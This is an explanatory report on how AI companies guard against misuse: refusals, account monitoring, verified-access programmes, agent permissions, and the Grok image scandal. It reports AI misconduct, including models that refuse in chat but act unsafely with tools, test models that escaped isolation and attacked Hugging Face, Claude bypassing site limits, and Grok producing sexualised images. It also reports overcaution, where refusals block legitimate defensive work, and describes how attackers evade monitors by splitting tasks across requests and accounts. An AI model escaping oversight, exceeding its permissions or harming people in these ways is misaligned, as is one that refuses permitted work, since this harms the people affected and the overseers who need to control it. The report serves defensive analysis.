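Refusals also hinder honest users. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, was investigating a break-in to its own systems when its main cloud-based model refused to analyse the evidence. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this kind of obstacle a "safety penalty" and warns that safeguards increasingly block legitimate defensive work. Investigators can switch to a model that refuses less, but they lose time during an attack, while an intruder who already uses an uncensored model has no such delay.

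## What can the design of an AI API do that refusals cannot?

A refusal is based on one request or conversation, but the company that hosts the model can also review a customer's whole history, check who the customer is and withdraw access. These controls are most useful against misuse that takes many requests. But they intrude on privacy, block some honest users and have no effect on a model that people have downloaded.

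*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, groups the safeguards companies currently use into five types. Two change the model itself: filtering its training data and training it further afterwards, which includes teaching it to refuse. Another two, monitoring and access control, apply while people are using the model. The fifth, testing before release, helps a company decide who should get the model and which safeguards it needs.

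*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on how well such safeguards work across real uses as limited, and notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Most of the case for monitoring and access control therefore rests on calculations, a few experiments and companies' published rules.

### Judging a user's requests together

Account-level monitoring can combine signs of misuse that are weak on their own. Suppose a man plans to run a fake charity after an earthquake. He asks a chatbot to write an appeal for donations, explain how payment companies check new merchants, and compare how quickly different bank transfers clear. Real charity workers ask the same things, so each request is only slightly suspicious. Say a fraudster is 1.3 times as likely as an honest user to make each request, and one user in 10,000 is a fraudster.

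Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the odds that the user is a fraudster after *n* requests:

odds = (1 / 9,999) × 1.3ⁿ

After one request, the chance is about 0.013%, and refusing would be absurd. After 40 requests, the odds have risen by a factor of 1.3⁴⁰, or about 36,000, to 3.6 to 1, which is a chance of about 78%. But if the man spreads the requests over four accounts that the company can't link, the company sees only ten requests from each, and the chance for each account is about 0.14%.

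The same figures limit the share of honest users the company would flag. A record with a combined ratio of 36,000 is 36,000 times rarer among honest users than among fraudsters, so at most one honest user in 36,000 can have such a record.

| Linked requests | Combined ratio | Chance of fraud | Honest users flagged at this level, per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.8 | 0.14% | Up to 72,500 |
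| 40 | 36,000 | 78% | Up to 28 |

A million users would include 100 fraudsters. If the company caught all of them after 40 requests, up to 22% of the accounts it flagged would belong to honest people. That is a reason for a person to read each flagged account's record before the company bans the user. To catch a fraudster after ten requests, the company might have to flag more than 7% of its honest customers.

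This calculation assumes that the requests are independent: once we know whether a user is honest, knowing one request doesn't help us predict the next. Real requests come in runs. A charity's new treasurer, for example, might spend a week asking only about payments. If 40 requests come from four such runs, and each run provides only as much evidence as one independent request, the combined ratio falls to 1.3⁴, or 2.9. The chance of fraud is then 0.03%, not the 78% that software would report if it treated all 40 requests as independent.

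### Testing defences that remember

Brown and colleagues, whose benchmark showed how often divided tasks get past refusals, also tested ways to detect such tasks. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter that read one message at a time, scored 0.60 on divided tasks. Even after the researchers trained it on examples of the same attack, it reached only 0.76, compared with 0.89 for jailbreaks.

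They then tried defences that keep a record of each user's requests. The simplest kept the most recent ones, up to about a hundred. This worked when half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but an attacker could defeat it by asking enough innocent questions to push the suspicious ones out of the record. A better version scored every request in a history of up to 400 and kept the 30 most suspicious, which a model then read together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when the model was Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 when it was the smaller trained filter.

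An AUC of 0.86 is less impressive when misuse is rare. A detector with roughly that score might catch 80% of misusers while flagging 10% of innocent users. If one user in 10,000 is a misuser, only about one in 1,250 flagged accounts would belong to a misuser. Mixing in innocent questions still considerably increased false alarms, even for the better defence. The test also favoured the defender, because the filter for suspicious requests had been given examples of the attack and the company could trace every request to the right user.

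#### When catching one request is enough

Monitoring can be unreliable and still work if the company bans a user after detecting a single dangerous request. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an argument from the period of GPT-4, supposes that someone needs at least 100 answers to make a biological weapon. The company's staff can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests, and its software puts a dangerous request in that group just 5% of the time. The chance of catching the user before the hundredth answer is

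1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994, or 99.4%.

If a service relies on refusals alone, repeated attempts help the attacker, who needs to succeed only once. Monitoring and bans change this because each attempt gives the company another chance to detect the attacker and cut off access.

The result depends heavily on the number of answers needed. If ten excellent answers were enough, the chance of catching the user would fall to 40%. Redwood Research doubts that so few would help much, but accepts that this point may be crucial. The calculation also assumes that each request carries an independent 5% risk of detection, but a user who finds wording that the software misses can reuse it. The proposed remedy is to have several different models check each request, since wording that gets past one may not get past the others.

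Many attackers would also be a problem, because about one in 200 would get through. Redwood Research would close the service, or make the monitoring much more reliable, once more than three criminal investigations were open.

For cybercrime, safeguards can miss more requests and still prevent most of the damage, because many people already hack for a living and the main danger is that AI makes their labour cheaper. That reasoning looks weaker for a model that can carry out a serious attack with little human help.

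### Who is asking?

A ban or a suspicious record is of little use if the person can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did after OpenAI banned her. Checking passports makes this harder and gives the police a name if a crime follows.

Identity checks also let a company answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Refusing everyone makes sense only when the expected harm from misusers outweighs the benefit to honest users. Suppose answering a misuser does 100,000 times as much harm as answering an honest user does good. If one user in 10,000 is a misuser, the expected harm per request is ten times the benefit, so the model should refuse. If checks reduce the share of misusers to one in a million, the expected harm is a tenth of the benefit, and the model should answer.

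*Navigating Dual-Use* (2024), by the security company Irregular, describes several options between simply allowing a request and simply refusing it. An AI company can allow the request and monitor it, allow it only for verified users, or refuse it and watch what the user does next. Irregular recommends requiring verification for more advanced techniques. Students and hobbyists have many reasons to ask about basic techniques, which they could look up anyway. Expert techniques are harder to find elsewhere, and most of the people who need them work for organisations that the AI company can identify.

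#### Cybersecurity schemes

Anthropic now uses this kind of graded access in its three-tier *Cyber Verification Program*, which it revised on 6 October 2026. The middle tier is named after red teams, which attack an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Individuals and organisations that do security work | Organisations that test defences by attacking them | Organisations with permission to test systems such as power grids |
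| What they disclose | Photo ID, the work they do and, for organisations, registration details | Also proof of expertise, such as certificates or an edited test report | Also their authority to test, and what the tier below prevents them from doing |
| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response and checks on software flaws | Authorised attacks and the development of attack tools | Tests of critical systems and research into the most severe techniques |
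| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

The US government helps review applications for the highest tier. Even there, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, and keeps its biology safeguards in place. In an earlier version of its rules, also from October, Anthropic said it might reject an organisation because someone could divert the capability or force the organisation to share access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

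OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. According to OpenAI, adults and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals for defensive work on several models. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and is for organisations, with a few exceptions for individuals. OpenAI may ask applicants about their identity, security experience and planned work.

OpenAI restricts its stronger models more tightly. GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer requests from Blue users, but GPT-6.2 Astra loosens its refusals only under Red. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. An administrator must also switch Daybreak on for particular users or projects, so an organisation's approval doesn't loosen the safeguards for all its staff at once.

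#### Biology schemes

The biology schemes put more of the responsibility on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, whose research must match their institutional mission. In the terms, OpenAI asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls on staff who might abuse their access, and a named person who monitors for this. An approved organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. In return, its scientists can use OpenAI's main models for work such as developing vaccines and analysing genomes.

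A separate scheme covers GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the company first offered it in April to qualified business customers in the United States and extended it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Customers must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own controls against misuse and let only approved users access the model.

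Anthropic's equivalent is less developed. In August 2026, Anthropic said its Claude Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, leaving biologists and chemists with its Opus models. It was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants.

### What the controls cost honest users

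Monitoring and identity checks require companies to keep information that some customers would prefer not to share. Anthropic normally requires everyone in its cyber programme to let it retain data so that it can check for misuse. It makes an exception for organisations that already had permission to use its Fable or Mythos models without retention. It also plans to let eligible organisations store the data on cloud systems they control.

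Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, for identity checks, and Persona collects and holds the user's ID and selfie. Anthropic can view these records, for example when a user appeals, but says it doesn't copy the images. TechRadar reported that some users worried about what else might happen to their data.

The controls also block people who are protecting their own systems. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. Claude Code found a flaw that could be fixed by changing one line, but a safeguard interrupted the work. He could have applied for an exemption, but he objected to handing over his ID, giving up control of his data and waiting days with no guarantee of approval. He instead used an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it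 and checked the repair.

Anthropic says that ordinary work such as reviewing code and patching known problems doesn't require verification. The engineer wanted proof that the flaw was real, which is closer to the exploit validation that Anthropic may block. But developers often need that proof to know whether a repair has worked. The case is one person's account, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Anthropic also warns that verified users may still have legitimate work refused.

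Scientists face similar obstacles. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Rules that rely on institutions also favour people who belong to one. An independent researcher can't apply for OpenAI's biology access, however careful they are. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes an academic plan for US university laboratories, but a small laboratory elsewhere would need a business agreement.

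Verification systems also make mistakes. In 2026, OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue while correcting a technical fault in its checks, and apologised. It told them to apply again but didn't promise to restore it. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes having access for more than a month, losing it because of the fault and then failing the new check. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a result, and the company doesn't allow retries or appeals. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which is fairer to honest people but gives dishonest ones another attempt.

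### Resold and stolen accounts

Even a rigorous passport check does not stop someone from stealing the account afterwards, and a verified account is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one because the model refuses fewer of its requests. In the earlier example, checks reduce misusers to one in a million and the harm is 100,000 times the benefit. If thieves controlled just one verified account in 20,000, the expected harm would be about five times the benefit, and refusing everyone would again be the better policy.

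This is why the schemes regulate how customers log in as well as who they are. Software that uses an API usually identifies itself with a key, a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic requires customers in its lowest tier to replace these keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting fixed or long-lived ones. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, and it accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses the customer has listed in advance. A thief who copied a password would still lack the device or the right address.

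These measures don't stop a verified customer from renting out access or running requests for someone else. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling access, passing other people's requests through it or building it into a product for outsiders. Anthropic also treats serving customers without approval as grounds for removal. These rules are still usage policies, and a company can enforce them only if it notices that a customer's work has changed.

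Even when nobody is cheating, a model's developer may also be unable to tell one person's history from another's if a company building on its API sends thousands of customers' requests through one account. Anthropic therefore reviews each outside service separately. It accepts services that give customers only finished work checked by the provider's staff, and some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers. It doesn't yet approve cyber products that let customers write their own prompts.

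The safeguards Anthropic can apply to a model also depend on how customers reach it. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't support the human review of automatic warnings that Anthropic's programme normally requires. Anthropic therefore offers the programme there only to organisations with an exemption from data retention.

### Staged release and suspension

A company can also release a model to a small group first, and testing before release may lead it to do so. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI responded to a similar risk by offering stronger tools to more people, with stricter checks for the more powerful tools.

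Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would limit the most advanced cyber capabilities of its next model, Astra, to a few partners. In July, models that OpenAI was testing had planned and carried out an attack on Hugging Face by themselves.

Staged release gives the first users time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. It helps only if they use that time, and everyone else remains exposed, without the tool that might have found their flaws. The restriction is also temporary, and by October any individual who did security work and had a paid Claude plan could apply for Defense Access, which includes later Mythos models.

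Suspension lets a company reverse a decision that turned out badly. Under its biology terms, OpenAI can suspend or end a customer's access without a refund, or demand more documents before the customer continues. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time. A user can rephrase a refused request, but a suspension stops all use of the account. Suspension can't take back answers the user already has, so it protects most when the harmful work is unfinished.

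### Limits on fine-tuning

Some APIs let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. A law firm might do this so that the model drafts contracts in the firm's style. Developers also use further training to make a model refuse requests, and a customer's fine-tuning can weaken those refusals.

Fine-tuning can also undermine monitoring. Redwood Research points out that a customer might teach the model something the monitoring models haven't been trained on, so that they miss dangerous answers. An AI company could allow fine-tuning of powerful models only under large corporate contracts. It could then investigate each customer closely, but small firms and most academics would lose a useful feature. Redwood Research gives no data on how often customers abuse fine-tuning or how much abuse this limit would prevent. A less restrictive option would be to test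 each fine-tuned model before the customer can use it, though testers would find only the abilities they thought to look for.

### Removing dangerous material from training

The controls described so far leave the dangerous ability in the model and regulate who can use it. A developer can instead remove material from the training data so that the model never learns part of that ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports emerging evidence that this can build in strong safeguards. It also warns that the experiments can be expensive and error-prone, and that results take a long time.

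Hacking may be unusually hard to remove from a model, because much of it is ordinary programming. Redwood Research judged similarly and proposed removing data only for biology. Under its plan, a company would leave certain biological material out of its main model's training data, then train a second version on that material and offer it only to people who passed an identity check. The second version might cost five times as much, so that customers would use it only when necessary. Most users would then have a model with little dangerous knowledge to extract, and the company could concentrate its monitoring on users of the second version.

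Unlike any control on accounts, removing part of a model's training still has some effect after people download the model. People can run a downloaded model without the developer seeing their requests, and no identity check or suspension applies to them, but the missing training still reduces what the model can do at first.

People can restore some of the knowledge left out of a model's original training. *Position* (2026), which warns that censors could use the same techniques as safety researchers, notes that a model can't produce the missing information unless someone trains it further or supplies the information in a prompt. Either is much cheaper than training a new model, but someone would still need to find the right material, which is harder for a novice than for an expert.

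Removal also affects both defenders and attackers. If a hospital's security team needs the missing knowledge to investigate a break-in, proving who they are won't help, because the model doesn't have it. Redwood Research's second version would solve this for verified customers, but only while the company kept that version on its own computers.

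## What changes when an AI agent can act through tools and accounts?

An agent can send an email, buy something or delete a file, so a company has to control the agent's actions as well as its writing. Refusals are less reliable for agents, because some models use tools to do what they refuse to do in chat. Controls outside the model, such as permissions and spending limits, can still block a harmful action. But many of them protect users from the agent's mistakes and do little against a user who intends harm.

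### How an agent carries out a task

An agent works in a loop. For example, OpenAI described an early-2025 model that operated a web browser by clicking, scrolling or typing until it decided it had finished or needed the user. Agents can also make tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as a request for a mail service to send a message.

Suppose a restaurant owner wants to hurt a rival's business on a Saturday. He has his AI agent book 30 tables at the rival's restaurant, under different names, for guests who don't exist. A rule could apply at four stages of each booking.

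| Stage | What happens | What a rule could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The owner asks for a table for four at seven o'clock | Whether the request is harmful | That nobody will turn up |
| Plan | The agent decides to find a free table and fill in the form | Whether each step is allowed | The plans it made for earlier bookings |
| Tool call | The agent submits the form | Whether it may use this website | The other 29 bookings |
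| Effect | The rival turns away real customers | Whether an unusual number of tables stay empty | Nothing, but the evening is already lost |

A model usually decides whether to refuse based on the instruction it receives. It could decline if the owner explained his purpose, but he has no reason to. A rule about text would not help either, because a booking form contains nothing forbidden. The harm comes from the number of bookings and the tables left empty on Saturday, so somebody would have to count the bookings or notice the empty tables.

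A sequence of ordinary actions can also go wrong by accident. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a man who used Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, shared the man's address and arranged a pickup, but he didn't realise anyone was coming. Most people selling something for collection take the same steps. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authorisation it already had. If it had authorisation, a stranger was on the way to the man's home without his knowledge even though every action was permitted.

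### Do models refuse less when they can act?

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that a model can refuse a harmful request in chat but make an unsafe tool call for the same request when it has tools. The study compared five open-weight models in both settings, using 384 matched sets of harmful requests for each model. In chat, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the requests. When given tools, Command-R-7B made an unsafe tool call for 11% of the requests it had refused in chat, and Qwen3-14B did so for 54%.

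Qwen3-14B refused more than half of the requests in chat, and no model refused more than 76%. So for between 27% and 41% of the harmful requests, Qwen3-14B refused in chat but took an unsafe action with tools. Changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) altered the size of this gap between chat and tool use but did not close it. This fits the prediction that a model will cause different amounts of harm in different products.

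Some of the gap may be chance, since a model that refuses a request once may accept it the next time, even in chat. The models are also weaker than those behind current consumer agents, which may behave differently. And an unsafe tool call may fail and so do no harm.

The measured gap in refusals between models with and without tools also depends on what researchers count as a refusal. A chatbot asked to send a threatening email might reply that it can't send email, then explain how to do it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) does not count this as a refusal, because the model lacked the ability and never objected to the harm. Counting it would exaggerate the gap, since the apparent refusal would disappear once the model had an email tool.

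A developer can also put a rule in the tool instead of in the model's instructions. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) compared the two, though it used unanswerable questions, to which the agents should have replied that they didn't know, rather than harmful requests. For three of the agents, an instruction in the prompt raised the share of such replies from 24% to 32%, while a refusal from the search tool raised it to 84%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the instruction worked better, raising the share from about 1% to 17%, while the tool's refusal raised it to only 3%.

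In both versions the rule was only text that the agent read, so the agent could still write an answer. A mail tool with no "send" function is a much firmer control, because the agent can't use it to send anything, whatever it has read or decided.

### Permissions and credentials

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do through a user's accounts. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse users can let the agent read from a service without letting it make changes. They can also limit a permission to one task, transaction or period of time. OpenAI's equivalent agents, called Dots, use read-only tools to read a user's connected apps when the user isn't working with them, according to Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026), which cites OpenAI's launch announcement. If a dot misunderstands an invoice while doing this, it can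 draw the wrong conclusion, but it can't use those tools to pay the invoice.

These settings protect honest users but don't stop a malicious user, who can grant every permission the plan requires. Workplaces are an exception, because an employer can set limits that its staff can't change. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that a member's saved approval doesn't override the workspace's restrictions. It also warns that limits on an app's direct actions don't necessarily cover information that ChatGPT retrieves from synced data. An employer could therefore block an app's direct access to a confidential file but leave its contents available through synced data.

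Separate credentials would let an agent act under its own name, with fewer rights than its user, but few services support this. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, on the same problem with human assistants, who either can act fully on your behalf and "basically defraud you" or can't do anything useful.

Companies have tried to keep secrets away from the agent. Meta designed Muse so that it can't directly see passwords or payment details and pays with a single-use virtual card, according to ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager. If a fraudster hides instructions in a web page that Muse reads, Muse can't reveal a password it never had. Once an agent is logged in, though, it may be able to do anything the account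 allows. Hiding the password also doesn't restrain a malicious user, who already has it.

### Which actions need the user's approval?

Both companies require approval for purchases but allow some other actions without it. OpenAI's permission rules apply to apps connected to ChatGPT in general.

| Action | OpenAI | Meta's Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a connected account | Depends on the user's setting | Depends on the access the user gave |
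| Sending an email | May need approval | Needs approval |
| Buying something | The user approves the purchase in ChatGPT Wallet | Each purchase needs separate approval |
| Low-risk actions | Can go ahead if the user's settings allow it | Can go ahead if the user authorised them earlier |

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which replaces the user's card details with a payment token, in November 2026. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI expects users to delegate more to their agents over time. *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (GeekRadar, 2026), citing Meta's announcement, reports that Muse must ask the user again at the checkout even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. Meta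 says Muse also asks before sending mail (Gear Live, 2026).

OpenAI's other rules are more flexible. Users may be able to choose "always ask", "allow read actions", "allow low-risk actions" or, for some apps, "allow all actions". OpenAI lists actions that may need extra review, including deleting a file, changing security settings and sharing sensitive personal information. It may also deny a request without giving the user a chance to approve it. Some personal users can choose "Always allow" for a connected account, but not for actions that need additional safety review.

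Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes a stricter approach. The company's agent, Work, stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system.

More approvals don't always make an agent safer. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving requests reflexively. Suppose an agent asks about every action and its user reads only 20% of the requests carefully. The user will catch about 20% of the harmful actions. If the agent asks only about actions that its software flags as risky, the user might read 90% of the requests carefully. If the software flags 80% of the harmful actions, the user will catch 72% of them (0.8 × 0.9). In this example, asking less often is better unless the software flags fewer than about 22% of the harmful actions.

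Software that rates actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. It might rate a price negotiation as low-risk and so never ask the seller whether he wants a buyer to come to his home. One approval request describing the whole arrangement would help him more than separate requests for each message.

Asking for confirmation doesn't stop a malicious user, because the person who approves the action is the one who wants the harm. Such a user can also give permission in advance, as some people in the Cisco Talos records did.

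### Limits on spending and speed

A spending limit works even when the user isn't paying attention, but it must cover the total. An agent that can spend up to £50 at a time without asking could still spend £980 on 20 purchases of £49. Limits that users set themselves protect them from mistakes, but to restrain a malicious user, a company must set a limit that the user can't raise.

Rate limits can do this. If the booking website allowed each customer two tables an evening, the restaurant owner would need 15 accounts to make his 30 bookings. The limit is also better placed on the website than on the agent, since the owner could use agents from several companies. The website would still need account-level monitoring to discover that the 15 accounts belonged to one person.

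Some services ban agents altogether. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use agents. A ban like this could stop the owner if Resy detected his agent, but it would also stop a parent who wanted an agent to find a table for a birthday.

### Isolation, logs and stop commands

An isolated environment limits what an agent can damage. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer. Each user's Muse runs on a separate virtual machine. Axios describes how another agent, OpenClaw, deleted files from Meta employee Summer Yue's Mac. An agent confined to a cloud computer couldn't have reached files stored only on her Mac. It could still delete email in an account its user had connected, because the connection gives it access to data outside the isolated machine.

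Muse also has a separate system, called Sentinel, that decides whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user. Gear Live quotes Meta as saying that nothing Muse does reaches the internet "unless the Sentinel approves it". This can restrain a malicious user as well as protect an honest one, if the user can't overrule a block. But Sentinel must still recognise the harm, which is hard when an action, such as a single restaurant booking, looks innocent on its own.

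Isolation can also fail. *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July had first broken out of an isolated test environment. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic changed the environment and not only the rule, suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations after unintended actions on real websites.

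Muse keeps an audit trail of its actions, and OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* states that OpenAI logs all app calls on its compliance platform. The seller on Marketplace could use such a record to discover that Muse had shared his address, but the buyer would still know it. A log helps against a malicious user only if someone other than that user reads it. Meta is working on a confidential version of Muse in which the company can't see inside the user's virtual workspace. That would improve privacy but probably leave Meta with less evidence of misuse.

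When OpenAI launched an earlier agent in July 2025, it said users could "stop tasks at any point", according to News Sniffer's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*. But the user has to notice a problem first, which is harder with an agent that works while the app is closed. Stopping the agent also doesn't recall an email it has already sent. A malicious user has no reason to stop the agent, so the company needs its own way to halt it, such as suspending the account.

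### What should an agent do when something blocks it?

Blocking one action doesn't necessarily end the task, because the agent may look for another way to finish it. Microsoft proposed a rule for this in its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published for public consultation in September 2026. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that under the draft a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and must accept being shut down.

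Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models is 37 pages long and should guide the company's own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

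If models followed this rule, they would avoid even the routes that nobody had thought to close. Permission settings can't achieve that, because someone has to anticipate each route. But a workaround is hard to define. If an online form rejects a phone number because it contains a space, the agent should remove the space and try again. If the form rejects a customer for being under 18, entering an earlier date of birth would be fraud. In both cases the agent changes an answer to get past an error message, so it has to understand why the form rejected the original answer.

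Microsoft published the draft before using it to train its models, so it is too early to know how well they will follow the rule. The company will need to test them with tools as well as in conversation, because the models in *Behavior Beyond Text* often took unsafe actions that they had refused to help with in chat.

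## How can an AI product's features undermine its usage policy?

A feature can undermine a usage policy by making a forbidden act quick, easy and public. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in other users' photographs, and Grok posted the results as public replies. The feature supplied both the photographs and an audience, which helps explain how Grok could publish so many of these images within days, though a stricter model would probably have prevented most of them.

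### What the policy forbade and the feature allowed

Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X. Its acceptable use policy (xAI, 2025) forbade violating people's privacy, depicting them "in a pornographic manner" and sexualising children. A picture of an adult in a bikini is not clearly pornographic, so the policy was vague about many of the images that followed. The company, now called SpaceXSI, has a more explicit policy in force from 14 August, which forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering their image to show them in a sexual context (SpaceXSI, 2026).

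Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently in violation of its usage policy, which had a clear rule on children from the start.

Grok has an account on X. When a user mentions it in a reply to someone's post, it answers in the same public thread. In December 2025, xAI added image editing. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that people who wanted a fake sexual image of a real person previously had to find a suitable tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere. On X, a user could do all of this with a single reply under a woman's holiday photo.

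### How many images did Grok publish?

Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

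The campaign group CCDH reached a higher figure. It classified 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January as sexualised, a definition that included anyone in underwear or swimwear. That implies about three million sexualised images in total. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH didn't examine the requests, so its total combines edited photographs of real people with images that Grok generated from text alone.

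CCDH also estimated that Grok had produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children. It found 101 in its sample of 20,000 and scaled up to the 4.6 million images Grok had posted in that period. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Nobody has individually assessed the images against the legal definition of child sexual abuse imagery, though some accounts describe all 23,000 that way.

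### What X changed, and what still worked

X restricted Grok twice in a week.

| Date in January 2026 | Restriction | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 (reports differ) | Only paying subscribers could create images through Grok's account on X | Paying subscribers could still make sexualised images |
| 14 | Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers | Grok still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits |
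| 14 | Grok on X would not generate images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where this is illegal | Users elsewhere were not covered by this block |

Conger and colleagues report that the first restriction greatly reduced the number of images and that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis after the second. But neither restriction applied to Grok's separate app or website.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a Reuters test of what the chatbot would still do. Nine reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 in a second round on 27 and 28 January. The lower rate could easily be due to chance. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity, so the test doesn't show whether Grok would have produced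 it.

*Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, also found that users could avoid the restrictions by going to Grok's website or using its image and video tool, Grok Imagine. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

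Abuse also continued in public, though its scale is unknown. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million of Grok's public conversations between 19 February and 27 March. Grok generated an image in about 50,000 of the conversations they could analyse. In 1,526 of these (3.05%), a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied.

The figures of 65% of images and 3% aren't comparable, so they aren't evidence that the restrictions reduced abuse. CCDH counted every sexualised image, including those of invented people, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations with an explicit request about a real person. They have no comparable figures from before the restrictions, so they can't say whether the rate rose or fell.

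#### Where the investigations stand

Neither the British nor the European investigation has reached a decision. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its case against X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, says it is still gathering evidence and is now concentrating on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. In a separate February update, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok service because the law mainly covers content that users share or find through a search. Ofcom's powers therefore had a gap similar to the one in the restrictions.

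The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January. The outcome was still open on 3 December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

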